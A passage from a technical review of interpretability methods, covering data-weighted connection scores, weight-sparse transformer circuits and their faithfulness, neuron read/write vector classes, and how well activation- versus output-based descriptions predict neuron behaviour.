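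The simplest version is expected residual attribution (ERA), which Turner and colleagues trace to earlier work on transcoders by Dunefsky and others. Write V for the virtual weight from feature i to feature j, and a for a feature's activation. Then

ERA = V × mean of [ aᵢ when aⱼ is above zero, and 0 otherwise ]

This is the average input that i sends directly to j, counting only the tokens on which j is active. The target-weighted version (TWERA) gives more weight to tokens on which j is strongly active, because weak activations are often polysemantic:

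TWERA = V × (mean of aᵢ × aⱼ) / (mean of aⱼ)

Suppose a source feature is active on one token in a thousand, always with a value of 10. Target A is never active on those tokens. Target B is active with a value of 1 on half of them and nowhere else. Target C is the same as B, but is also active with a value of 1 on another 2% of the corpus.

| Target | Virtual weight | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
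| A | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.002 | 4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.002 | 0.1 |

A ranks first by virtual weight but last by both data-weighted scores, ERA and TWERA. ERA can't distinguish B from C, but TWERA can, because the source is active whenever B fires and accounts for very little of C's activity.

In an 18-layer model, the researchers tried this on a feature that promotes the names of games. Many of its largest virtual weights led to features with no visible connection to games. When they ranked the connections by TWERA, most of the unrelated features disappeared, while another game-name feature and one for ultimate frisbee stayed. They got a similar improvement without either formula by considering only features that were active on at least 10 of 10,000 two-digit addition problems. Most of the virtual weights between those features made sense as steps in addition.

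Arora and colleagues calculate data-dependent connections between neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. They run the model on an input, then hold fixed the divisor in each normalisation, the attention pattern and the nonlinear part of each neuron's Swish function. They can then treat the model as linear for that input, except where gated neurons multiply two responses, and there they split the credit equally between the two. One backward pass then estimates a neuron's effect on the output. The estimate includes indirect routes through attention and other neurons, which an ordinary connection weight leaves out, but it applies only to that input.

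ERA and TWERA are harder to apply to neurons than to transcoder features because they rely on a clear difference between active and inactive, and a Swish or GELU neuron is almost never exactly zero. Positive and negative products could also cancel in the average for gated neurons.

### What the corpus leaves out

The main objection to data-weighted connections is that they depend on the corpus. Target A scores zero if it never fires with the source, but another corpus might contain a passage on which both fire, and there the weight of 2 would matter. Activation records have the same weakness with rare behaviour, and so do effectiveness and helpfulness, since Turner and colleagues measured both on the training text.

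A model's training text is the right choice for explaining what the model learned, because training could only reward connections that helped on that text. Safety researchers also need to know what happens on unusual inputs. Interference weights are real connections, and Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that these weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. They think alignment research can probably ignore interference weights in most cases, but they aren't fully convinced. Until someone tests this, researchers worried about adversarial inputs should keep the raw list as well.

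TWERA also has problems on ordinary text. It can rank an extremely small virtual weight near the top if the two features often fire together, so two features that both respond to legal documents could look closely connected when neither has much effect on the other. TWERA is also poor at detecting inhibition. If one feature switches another off, the second has an activation of zero, and the inhibition adds nothing to the connection's TWERA score. When Turner and colleagues calculate effectiveness, they avoid this by working out what the second feature's activation would have been without the weight. This matters for features such as one they found for newlines, whose most important token connections are negative.

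### Training a model with few connections

One can train a model that has very few connections from the start, instead of sorting useful connections from idle ones after training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) did this with small GPT-2-style models trained on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest entries in every weight matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

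A connection weight is a sum over the coordinates of the stream. In an ordinary model, every neuron reads from and writes to every coordinate, so even two unrelated neurons almost never have a connection weight of exactly zero. With sparse training, an earlier neuron might write to only three coordinates and a later one read from three others, in which case their connection weight is exactly zero. Sparse training also makes individual coordinates significant in a way they aren't in ordinary models, because rotating the stream would destroy the zeros.

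Leo Gao argues in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that weight sparsity is a very straightforward way to be sure of having no interference weights. But Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and don't expect sparse models to reach the level of frontier models.

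They tested the models on 20 simple coding tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they trained a mask to find the smallest set of components that could do the task while every other component was held at its average activation. The resulting circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as those from an ordinary model with the same overall loss.

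The quotation-mark circuit has only nine connections. One neuron in the first MLP activates on either kind of opening mark, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second's to the end of the string. The neurons and the parts of the attention head in this circuit have a total of 41 connections to the rest of the model, so a researcher might have found the circuit from the weights without knowing the task.

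That would be much harder with their circuit for closing nested lists, which uses six main components with 283 connections to the rest of the model. But understanding it led to a successful prediction. The circuit measures nesting by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the whole text, so a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list too early. Both the full sparse model and ordinary models of similar ability made this mistake.

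### Whether pruned circuits belong to the model

Small circuits could still misrepresent what the full model does. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the work with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again tended to have smaller circuits that looked interpretable, but pruning could also find circuits for things the model didn't do.

In one test, Drori replaced a sensible task, choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, with a meaningless one. The pruned model had to follow male names with "is" and female names with "when". A circuit of about 30 components did this with over 95% accuracy. The real task needed about 10 components for a similarly low loss. In other circuits, components had different functions before and after pruning. One detected questions in the pruned model, but its activation in the full model didn't predict whether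 a sentence was a question.

Another test used sentences with two names, followed by "him" or "her" to match the first. In all the sentences that Drori used for pruning, the two names had opposite genders. A circuit could therefore get the pronoun right by reading the first name, or by a shortcut, choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The full model chose the right pronoun in 81% of sentences where both names had the same gender, so it can't have relied on the shortcut. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the required loss, but many of those produced circuits that used only the shortcut.

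Pruning can go wrong in this way because it searches directly for a low loss. It may remove important components whose effects happen to cancel out. Removing components also shrinks the vector that enters the final layer norm, which then scales up what remains. When Drori prevented this rescaling, the circuits needed many more components to reach the same loss.

Drori blames the pruning method, not sparse training. Drori also set removed components to zero, while Gao and colleagues held them at their average values. In hindsight, Drori thinks averages may have given more faithful circuits. The criticism therefore casts more doubt on the sixteenfold figure than on the nested-list circuit, which correctly predicted a mistake by the unpruned model.

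*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* avoids this problem by removing one weight at a time from an otherwise intact model. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim set a single MLP weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote short Python functions to describe those places. To test a function, they restored the weight only at the places the function identified. They accepted the function if this recovered at least 75% of the weight's effect on the loss and restoring the weight everywhere else instead recovered no more than 25%.

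On new text, about 15% of the nonzero weights in the sparse code model had a description that passed reliably, compared with 9.6% in Drori's sparse story model and 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. The ordinary models had scored 13.2% and 12.0% on the text used to write the descriptions, so most of those passes were not repeated on new text. Each of these weights links a neuron to one coordinate of the stream, not to another neuron.

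## Whether what a neuron reads matches what it writes

When GPT-4 labels a neuron "weather", it describes the text on which the neuron fires. A neuron that fires on "weather" could strengthen the model's representation of weather, erase it, or promote a word that often comes next, such as "forecast". Readers can easily mistake the label for a description of the neuron's effect, and expect the model to say more about the weather whenever the neuron is active.

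Researchers have used two tests of whether what a neuron reads matches what it writes. Some check whether the neuron promotes the word that follows its trigger in real text, and others compare the directions of its read and write vectors. A neuron that reads "weather" and writes "forecast" could pass the first test even if its read and write vectors point in different directions.

### The agreement rate

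If MLPs are key-value memories, as *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still describes them, each value should suit its key. Geva, Schuster and colleagues tested this in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) on a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons in each layer. Geva's later study of write vectors calls this model WikiLM.

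"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" identified what triggers a neuron from its activations. For each of 160 neurons, graduate students looked for patterns shared by at least three of the 25 sentence openings with the highest activations. They found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were shallow, such as openings that end in "substitutes". From layer 10 onwards, they were more often topics, such as television shows.

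"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" took a prediction from each neuron's weights by projecting its write vector onto the vocabulary, then compared the top token with the token that came next in the neuron's most activating example. The agreement rate, the share of neurons for which the two tokens matched, was close to zero in layers 1 to 10 and then rose to 3.5%, or about 140 neurons in a layer.

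Geva and colleagues compare the agreement rate with 0.0004%, the chance that a random token from the vocabulary is right. That baseline is too low because some tokens are far more common than others. "The" makes up roughly 5% of English text, so if "the" were the top token for every write vector, the agreement rate would be around 5% even with no link between triggers and predictions. A fairer baseline would pair each write vector with another neuron's top example.

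The individual neurons are better evidence. Geva and colleagues took the 100 write vectors whose projections gave the highest probability to a single token, 97 of which were in layers 11 to 16, and looked at the top 50 examples for each. For 46 of the 100, the predicted token came next in at least one example. One match in 50 is an easy criterion to meet, but some neurons matched far more often. "Part" came next in 92% of one neuron's examples, such as "owing in large part", and "line" in 84% of another's. These words aren't common enough in general to explain such high rates.

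The agreement rate is also a strict test. If a neuron fires before dates and promotes all twelve months about equally, its top token will match the next token only about one time in twelve, even though it always promotes the correct month. Neurons also produce the prediction jointly. In at least 68% of the cases Geva and colleagues examined, the top token of a layer's combined output was not the top token of any of its neurons.

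The near-zero rate in the lower layers is harder to interpret. Those neurons may write something unrelated to their triggers, or they may write something related in a form that the unembedding can't decode. Geva and colleagues suggest the second explanation, but a near-zero agreement rate is consistent with both.

### Two neurons that fire on the same text

Comparing the read and write vectors directly avoids this problem, because it doesn't involve the vocabulary. Suppose the stream has two dimensions, the first for "Ireland" and the second for "Dublin". Two ReLU neurons have the same read vector and no bias, and the stream currently contains only "Ireland".

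| | Enrichment neuron | Depletion neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Read vector | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Write vector | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| Cosine similarity of the two | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Stream before | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Activation | 2 | 2 |
| Vector added | (1.6, 1.2) | (−1.6, 1.2) |
| Stream after | (3.6, 1.2) | (0.4, 1.2) |

An enrichment neuron adds more of the direction it detects, and a depletion neuron removes it. In this example, one neuron of each type fires on "Ireland" with the same strength, so their top-activating examples and average token activations are identical. Both add the same amount of "Dublin", but "Ireland" is still the larger coordinate after the enrichment neuron fires, while "Dublin" is larger after the depletion neuron fires.

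A gated neuron has two read vectors, so it can detect one thing only when another is present. Suppose the gate vector is (0, 1), the input vector is (1, 0), and ReLU again stands in for Swish. When the stream is at (2, 1), the gate response is 1 and the input response is 2, so the activation is 2. A write vector of (1, 0) then moves the stream to (4, 1), and one of (−1, 0) moves it to (0, 1).

At (−2, 1) the activation is −2. The first neuron moves the stream to (−4, 1), and the second again moves it to (0, 1). So the enriching version amplifies the stream's component along its input vector, whether positive or negative, and the depleting version cancels it. If the second coordinate is negative, neither neuron changes the stream.

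With the real Swish function, a slightly negative gate response reverses these effects. At (2, −1), the gate gives −0.27 and the activation is −0.54. The enriching neuron reduces the first coordinate to 1.46, while the depleting neuron raises it to 2.54.

### Six classes of gated neuron

In 2025, Gerstner and Schütze applied this comparison to every MLP neuron in 12 models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. The comparison took less than a minute per model, whereas recording the top-activating examples for one OLMo model took about 25 hours.

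They sorted neurons by two cosine similarities, one between the input and write vectors and one between the gate and write vectors. They ignored the sign of the gate-write similarity, which is arbitrary in a gated neuron. They treated a similarity as clearly different from zero if its absolute value exceeded 0.5. The last column of the table gives each class's share of the 352,256 neurons in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model.

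| Class | Input and write vectors | Gate and write vectors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Above 0.5 | Beyond ±0.5 | 0.07% |
| Conditional enrichment | Above 0.5 | Within ±0.5 | 34.7% |
| Depletion | Below −0.5 | Beyond ±0.5 | 0.2% |
| Conditional depletion | Below −0.5 | Within ±0.5 | 3.5% |
| Proportional change | Within ±0.5 | Beyond ±0.5 | 6.8% |
| Orthogonal output | Within ±0.5 | Within ±0.5 | 54.6% |

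A proportional change neuron writes along its gate vector, and its input vector detects something else that determines the amount and sign of what it writes. An orthogonal output neuron writes in a direction that neither its gate vector nor its input vector strongly detects.

About 45% of the OLMo neurons therefore write along a direction they read. Chance can't explain this, because similarities between random directions in the model's 4,096-dimensional stream would have a standard deviation of about 0.016. Still, a similarity of 0.5 is a loose match, because only a quarter (0.5²) of the write vector's squared length lies along the read vector. Similarities close to 1 or −1 are very rare, and Gerstner and Schütze conclude that most of these neurons add information related to what they read instead of just repeating it.

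How common each class is depends strongly on depth. In Llama-3.2-3B, which the paper presents as typical, a quarter of neurons write along a direction they read, but the share reaches half in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of the neurons in that quarter are conditional enrichment neurons. In all 12 models, the median similarity between input and write vectors is positive in the early-middle layers and negative at the end. The few late neurons that write along a direction they read are often proportional change or depletion neurons.

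Some models depart from this pattern. In Yi, 68% of the neurons in the first layer are conditional enrichment neurons. These neurons almost disappear in the layers that follow, then increase again from layer 11. In the smaller OLMo model, conditional depletion neurons make up 17% of layer 9, just past the middle of its 16 layers.

Gerstner and Schütze connect the pattern to earlier work on how models recall facts. After a model processes a name such as "Egypt", its early and middle layers add related facts to the stream, and later layers pick out the information needed to predict the next token. Enrichment neurons would suit the stage that adds facts, and depletion neurons would suit a stage that removes whatever isn't useful for that prediction.

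A few early neurons fit this account. One in layer 4 of OLMo fires on "Egypt", has "Egypt" among the top tokens for all three of its vectors, and promotes "ian", as in "Egyptian". But Gerstner and Schütze describe most of their inspections of early neurons as quick and dirty, and they left testing the explanation, by ablating each class of neuron, for later work. The weights show that early neurons write along the directions they read, but not that factual recall depends on this.

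The pattern also doesn't extend to older models. In current models, depletion neurons, which write against what they read, appear mostly in the later layers. Gurnee and colleagues' measurements show that in GPT-2 they appear mostly in the earlier layers.

### Double checking

Token lists often suggest that a gated neuron's gate and input vectors detect related things, even though the two vectors are nearly at right angles in most gated neurons. For example, in one orthogonal output neuron in a late OLMo layer, the two vectors have a similarity of −0.03, yet "here" is a top token for both.

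Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking. In two dimensions, a neuron's read vectors could be (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles. Each has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with (1, 1), so a concept in that direction activates both. If both read vectors were (1, 0), the neuron would respond strongly and positively to half of all directions in the plane. With (1, 0) and (0, 1), both responses are positive for only a quarter of directions, so the neuron detects its concept more precisely.

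A low cosine similarity therefore doesn't prove that two vectors, including a neuron's read and write vectors, have different meanings. Some neurons in the orthogonal output class may have a closer link between trigger and effect than their class suggests. Gerstner and Schütze found no separate cluster of neurons with cosine similarities around zero. Many neurons in the orthogonal output class belong to clusters that lean towards enrichment or depletion but fall short of the cutoff.

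### Neurons that suppress their own trigger

The clearest evidence that a neuron's trigger can mislead comes from OPT, a family of ReLU models from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) looked for neurons that detect particular tokens. For each of more than 5 million tokens of varied text, they recorded only whether each neuron was active.

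Voita and colleagues identified detectors in three steps. They first selected neurons for which between one and five tokens accounted for at least 95% of activations. For each neuron, they then kept only the tokens that activated it at least 95% of the times they occurred. The neuron counted as a detector if the remaining tokens still accounted for at least 95% of its activations. The largest model had 5,351 detectors, most of which each responded to variants of one word.

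This is about as strong as activation evidence gets, because each detector fires whenever its word appears and almost never otherwise. A researcher could reasonably call one of them a "weather" neuron. Voita and colleagues then projected the detectors' write vectors onto the vocabulary and examined the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens.

| Tokens that activate the neuron | Among the most promoted | Among the most suppressed |
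|---|---|---|
| "weather" and variants | "patterns", "conditions" | "weather" |
| "school" and variants | "girl", "boy", "district" | "school", "schools" |
| "title" and variants | "holder", "holders" | "title", "titles" |

These neurons promote words that could come next and suppress the word that triggered them. This fits the model's task of predicting the next token, since "weather" rarely follows "weather". Researchers had generally assumed that later additions only obscure information about the current token. Voita and colleagues conclude that the model also explicitly removes it, as Elhage and colleagues had suspected from limited evidence.

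More than 80% of the detectors write in a direction that points away from their triggers. A random write vector would point away from a given token about half the time, but with thousands of detectors, chance can't account for the difference. Voita and colleagues did not switch the neurons off to see whether the current token stayed in the stream, so the evidence for removal comes from the weights alone. The words at the top of the lists are less certain than those at the bottom, because these neurons are in the first half of the network, where interpreting write vectors through the unembedding is often unreliable.

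Gated models have similar neurons. One late OLMo neuron has "YouTube" as the top token for both of its read vectors. Its write vector ranks "YouTube" almost last and promotes "views", "channels" and words beginning with "subscrib". Gerstner and Schütze's cutoff puts this neuron in the orthogonal output class, although its token lists show that it suppresses the token it detects.

### One output with several triggers

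Voita and colleagues started from triggers and found unexpected effects. Neo and colleagues instead chose next-token neurons, like the one for "an", by the token each promotes, and then searched for their triggers.

For each neuron, Neo and colleagues took the 20 prompts out of 10,000 that activated it most. They cut words from the start of each prompt for as long as the neuron kept at least 80% of its original activation. They then took the dot product of each attention head's output with the neuron's read vector, which gives the head's contribution to the neuron's input. They counted a head as active on a prompt if its contribution was more than two standard deviations above the average.

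One trigger label would not be enough to describe the neuron that promotes "as". One head sends it input in phrases such as "as early as" and "as high as", but not in "such as" or "so long as", where the neuron's input must come from elsewhere. In GPT-2 Medium, a neuron that promotes "day" receives input from one head after "one" in sentences about hopes for the future, and from another head after "present-" or "modern-". These contexts have little in common apart from the word that comes next.

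As with the "number" neuron, the output token weights show what the contexts have in common. The top-activating passages also show this if they include the following word, but an explanation based only on the text up to the activation can omit this and make the neuron look polysemantic.

It is less clear how often heads divide the work this neatly. Neo and colleagues asked GPT-4 to describe the contexts in which each head was active, then to predict the head's activity on ten new prompts from that description alone. The average score was 0.575, where guessing would score 0.5. Heads that feed randomly chosen late neurons scored lower, so selecting neurons by their output helped, but most descriptions were only slightly better than chance. This was partly because GPT-4 could not recognise heads that respond to a repeated phrase. It described them vaguely or attributed their activity to the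 length of the prompt.

A neuron with a clear output doesn't necessarily have a matching input. In OLMo, 63% of the neurons that Gerstner and Schütze classed as prediction neurons had outputs orthogonal to their inputs, a slightly higher share than among neurons in general.

### Input scores and output scores

This problem affects people who steer a model by turning up an internal unit to move the text towards a chosen concept. They usually pick a unit because it fires on the concept. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) showed that this can work poorly for sparse-autoencoder features in two Gemma-2 models.

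They gave each feature two scores, both based on the 20 tokens at the top of its vocabulary projection. The input score uses the passages on which the feature fires strongly. It is the share of the most activating tokens in those passages that are also among the 20. The output score comes from an intervention. Arad and colleagues ran the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and then ran it again with the feature turned up very high. For each run they took whichever of the 20 tokens ranked highest and calculated

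P = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

The output score is P with the feature turned up minus P without that intervention. If the intervention makes a listed token the most likely one, raising its probability from almost 0 to 0.8, the score is about 0.8.

The input score resembles the agreement rate, but it compares the projection with the token that activates the feature, whereas Geva and colleagues used the next token. A feature with a clear trigger can therefore have an input score of zero if it promotes tokens other than the ones it fires on.

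Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from each layer. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third the pattern reversed, and features in between scored low on both. Few features scored high on both.

A feature in layer 8 of the smaller model has a top-20 list full of variants of "primary", an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. When the researchers strongly amplified it, the model repeated "school", as though it had just read "primary". A feature in layer 22 has variants of "hair" at the top of its list, an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. When it was amplified to a suitable strength, the model wrote a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

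Some features with two high scores also wrote something other than the obvious concept. One had "contact" as its top token, but turning it up made the model repeat "lenses", a lower-ranked token. The feature seems to represent having just read "contact", and the model responds with a word that would follow it.

To test whether output scores help with steering, Arad and colleagues generated 50 short texts for each feature and counted the listed tokens. The texts averaged 0.5 to 0.6 of these tokens across all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for features with output scores of at least 0.9. Random subsets of the same size showed no significant improvement. Because the output score and this count use the same token list, some of the gain follows from how the two are defined.

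The AxBench benchmark gives a more independent test because it also rates whether the text is fluent and follows instructions. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average rating in layer 20 of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model from 0.29 to 0.55, and in layer 31 from 0.39 to 0.47. These are increases by factors of 1.9 and 1.2 over Arad and colleagues' own unfiltered results. The two- to threefold overall gain they describe is relative to the benchmark's published results for sparse autoencoders. Asking for the concept in a prompt still scored far higher, at about 1.07.

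*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports, across several tasks and steering methods, that choosing features only by how well their activations track a behaviour doesn't find the most effective ones. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) first selects 300 features that fire more often on the task than on neutral text, then discards any that barely change the model's output probabilities when held at a fixed value.

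These results carry over to neurons only in part. The features came from a sparse autoencoder trained to reconstruct the residual stream, so they describe what is already in the stream, while a neuron changes it. This is why an early feature for "primary" can have that token at the top of its list, while an early OPT neuron that detects "weather" writes an update that suppresses that token.

### Telling a real mismatch from a faulty summary

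Predicting the next token often requires a neuron to read one thing and write another. For example, the OLMo neuron with "here" at the top of both read lists promotes "there", and its strongest activation comes after "here or", which "there" completes as an ordinary English phrase. When the trigger and the promoted token seem mismatched, the first thing to check is whether one could follow the other in a text.

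It isn't always obvious whether what a neuron reads matches what it writes. Another OLMo neuron promotes "when" and had its strongest activation after "at", although "at when" is not English. The sentence where this happened seems to come from a machine-made paraphrase, in which software had replaced "at once" with "at as soon as". Gerstner and Schütze found a version of the same text that did contain "at when", and suspect that the model saw it in training. If they are right, the neuron learned the odd pairing and neither list is wrong.

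In other cases the summary is wrong, for example when a list for a gated neuron doesn't account for Gerstner and Schütze's four sign combinations. A neuron's class can be misleading for the same reason. The "again" neuron is classed as a depletion neuron, with a similarity of −0.85 between its input and write vectors, but it can reinforce "again" when its gate response is slightly negative.

A mismatch can also arise because the description of what the neuron reads is wrong. Voita and colleagues found neurons in OPT that respond to a token's position in the text, whatever the token is. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten such neurons together cover every position. Their top-activating examples are still passages of text, so a reader may well find a topic that the passages share. If the write vector has nothing to do with that topic, the mismatch comes from the reader's mistake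 about the trigger, not from the neuron combining two unrelated concepts.

In the early layers, a mismatch between what triggers a neuron and its list of output tokens is weak evidence, because the list may be meaningless. The cosine similarity between the read and write vectors is a better first check, since a strongly positive or negative value indicates enrichment or depletion without relying on a token list. A value near zero is inconclusive, and the researcher then has to change the neuron's activation and measure the effect on the output.

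## Which summary better predicts what a neuron does

An accurate summary of a neuron should help predict what the neuron does on text not used to make the summary. Some researchers test this by using the summary to predict when the neuron fires. Others strongly activate the neuron and check whether the model's output changes as the summary implies. Nearly all of these tests score a written description instead of the list it was written from, so the results also depend on the language model that wrote the description.

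### OpenAI's score and its baselines

Most later tests build on the one that Bills and colleagues designed for GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 wrote an explanation of a neuron, then simulated the neuron by using only that explanation and a new 64-token passage to predict its activation at every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is 1 if they rise and fall together exactly and 0 if they are unrelated. *NeuronScope* (2026), a recent framework for explaining polysemantic neurons, still uses this formula.

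*Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024) reports that the average score was only 0.15 and that scores were lower in deeper layers. Bills and colleagues raised the scores by asking GPT-4 to think of counterexamples and revise its explanation, but GPT-4 still did worse than people. Scores dropped when the explainer saw weaker activations as well as the strongest ones.

That drop may be due as much to the score as to the neurons. The earlier neuron activates weakly on every "lemon" and strongly on the rare uses of "bank" that mean the side of a river. If the simulator follows each explanation perfectly, "river banks" has a correlation of 0.98 over all 2,000 uses of the two words, while "lemons" has a correlation of 0.11, even though it covers most of the neuron's total activation. Correlation gives the most weight to values far from the average, so the ten strong activations affect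 the score more than the thousand weak ones.

A written explanation should also do better than simpler predictors. Dan Mossing, one of the OpenAI researchers, built two such predictors. One predicts activations from input token weights, and the other looks up each token's average activation in a table. Atkinson and Feucht describe another comparison in which GPT-4 wrote its explanation from the tokens at the top of that table instead of from passages.

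Both predictors give a token the same value wherever it occurs. No predictor with this limitation can correlate better with the real activations than the table of averages, at least on the text that supplied the averages. If the input token weights score lower than the table, the gap measures how poorly they capture the tokens' average activations. The gap between the table's score and a perfect correlation of 1 measures how much the neuron depends on context. For the lemon and bank neuron, the table scores only 0.11, because it predicts 0.2 at every "bank".

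Mossing compared neurons with these baselines to find ones that do something more complicated than detect tokens, including some that respond to similes. The word "like" can introduce a simile or express a preference, and neither baseline can distinguish the two uses.

Simulation takes a lot of compute because a large model has to predict an activation for every token. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023) uses a measure that needs less compute, the similarity between a new explanation and OpenAI's explanation of the same neuron. However, an explanation can score well on this measure by repeating OpenAI's mistakes.

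### Separate tests for inputs and outputs

A simulator predicts only when a neuron fires. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, scored descriptions on what a unit does to the output as well. They gave GPT-4o-mini one of three kinds of evidence and asked for a description:

- top-activating examples;
- the vocabulary projection of the write vector, as a list of the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens;
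- the tokens whose logits changed most when the researchers held the unit at a high value on 32 random prompts.

The projection takes a single matrix multiplication. The logit changes require running the model, but they include indirect effects through later layers.

For the input test, another language model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not. The description passed if the unit's highest activation in each sentence was, on average, greater for the first group. Like the precision test of Huang and colleagues, this test uses newly written text, but it is much more lenient. A description unrelated to the neuron would pass about half the time, provided the neuron is always at least slightly active.

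Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested sparse-autoencoder features in three models, as well as 2,560 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (80 from each layer). The input results for the neurons were as follows.

| Evidence behind the description | Share that passed the input test |
|---|---|
| Top-activating examples | 85.6% |
| Top-activating examples, best of many attempts (Transluce) | 89.8% |
| Vocabulary projection | 71.2% |
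| Logit changes | 74% |
| Projection and logit changes | 72.4% |
| Examples and projection | 86.7% |
| Examples and logit changes | 87.2% |
| All three | 86.2% |

Activation-based descriptions are clearly better at predicting when a neuron fires. The 71.2% for the projection is still well above one half, even though a neuron's write vector has no direct role in making it fire. One likely reason is that many neurons write along a direction they read.

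The output test reversed the ranking. The researchers amplified a unit at four strengths while the model continued each of three open-ended prompts, such as "I think". They did the same with two random units, then asked GPT-4o-mini which of the three sets of texts matched the description. Guessing would succeed a third of the time. The two output-based methods beat top-activating examples, including Transluce's selected descriptions, often by a wide margin.

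No method did very well on MLP units. The best output scores for these units were between 45% and 50%, compared with about 66% for residual stream features. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that each MLP changes the stream only gradually, which would make its units harder to steer with. They also describe this test as fairly noisy.

Descriptions that combined all three kinds of evidence generally did best on both tests. For Gemma-2 features, the gain over the best single method was 6% to 10%. The gain was much smaller on the input test for Llama neurons, where adding logit changes to the examples raised the pass rate from 85.6% to 87.2%, a difference about the same as the margin of error. Transluce's descriptions did better on that test without using any output evidence.

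Combining the two summaries helps mainly because the description then covers both what activates the unit and what the unit promotes. For example, one feature fires mainly on competitive business and financial text and promotes the concept of war. Neither fact is very informative alone, but together they suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared example-based and projection-based descriptions for 100 Gemma features, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of features. For 23% they covered different aspects that made sense together, for another 23% the projection gave a more general version of the same concept, and for 13% there was no clear relation.

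The projection also helped with "dead" sparse-autoencoder features, which never fired on the corpus and so have no top-activating examples. For each of 1,850 dead features, the researchers built 1,600 prompts from the feature's output lists and descriptions. These prompts activated 62% of the residual-stream features at least once, but only 9.1% of the MLP features. In 73% of the successes, one listed token after the start-of-text marker was enough. Some successes may be luck, given 1,600 attempts per feature.

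A summary with a good input score may not have a good output score. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite 2024 work by Paulo and others that found a negative correlation between several input-based scores and an intervention-based score.

### WeightLens

A fairer test of weights on the input side would use the read vector. WeightLens, a method from *Circuit Insights*, does this for transcoder features. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues apply it one layer at a time, from the start of the model to the end:

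1. Multiply the feature's read vector by every token's embedding and keep only the outliers as candidate triggers. The cutoff is 4 standard deviations in GPT-2 Small and 4.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. Do the same with the write vector and the unembeddings to find the tokens that the feature promotes.
2. Calculate the virtual weight from every feature in every earlier layer and keep the outliers beyond 3 standard deviations. Add the tokens that already describe those earlier features to the candidates.
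3. Run the model on the candidate tokens and discard any that don't activate the feature. Merge different forms of the same word.

The second step can give a feature triggers that are missing from its own token list. Suppose an early feature fires on "Paris" and writes a direction that a later feature reads. "Paris" then becomes a candidate trigger for the later feature because it describes the earlier one, even if the embedding of "Paris" has almost no weight on the later feature.

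This step also lets in a lot of noise. If virtual weights followed a bell curve, about one in 740 would exceed 3 standard deviations by chance. A Gemma transcoder layer with about 16,000 features would contribute around 22 such connections, so a feature in layer 20 could pick up triggers from several hundred unrelated features. The check in the third step keeps these triggers out of the description. The tokens a feature promotes are not checked this way, and Golimblevskaia and colleagues treat them as optional because they may be noisy.

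WeightLens produced a validated description for only 58.8% of features in GPT-2, 32.7% in Gemma and 25.4% in Llama. The remaining features usually respond to context, so no single token describes them. Activation-based descriptions of those features were also poor, which suggests that the features are hard to describe with any current method.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues evaluated about 250 Gemma features per layer on four measures, using a language model as the judge:

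- Clarity: whether someone could use the description to write text that activates the feature.
- Responsiveness: whether the feature activates more on such text than on random text.
- Purity: whether the feature activates mainly on text that fits the description.
- Faithfulness: whether amplifying the feature changes the output as the description implies.

WeightLens generally had higher clarity and responsiveness but lower purity than the activation-based methods. The third step explains much of this pattern. Every token in a WeightLens description has already activated the feature, so new sentences containing those tokens will probably activate it too. But the method doesn't search for other triggers, and purity falls if the feature also fires on things the description leaves out. Activation-based descriptions tended to be too general, which has the opposite effect. Faithfulness was low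 for every method.

The share of features with validated descriptions depends on layer depth. In all three models, many early features fire reliably on specific tokens. The share then drops in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama. Layer 12 of Gemma was the hardest to read from weights, because most of its features respond to very specific patterns in context. The share partly recovers in later layers. In layer 21, some features connect a word to the one that usually follows it, as in "apologize for" and "will be".

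GPT-2 has no such drop in the middle. Golimblevskaia and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from rotary position embeddings, which Gemma and Llama use to encode the distance between tokens. The models differ in many other ways, so this is only a guess.

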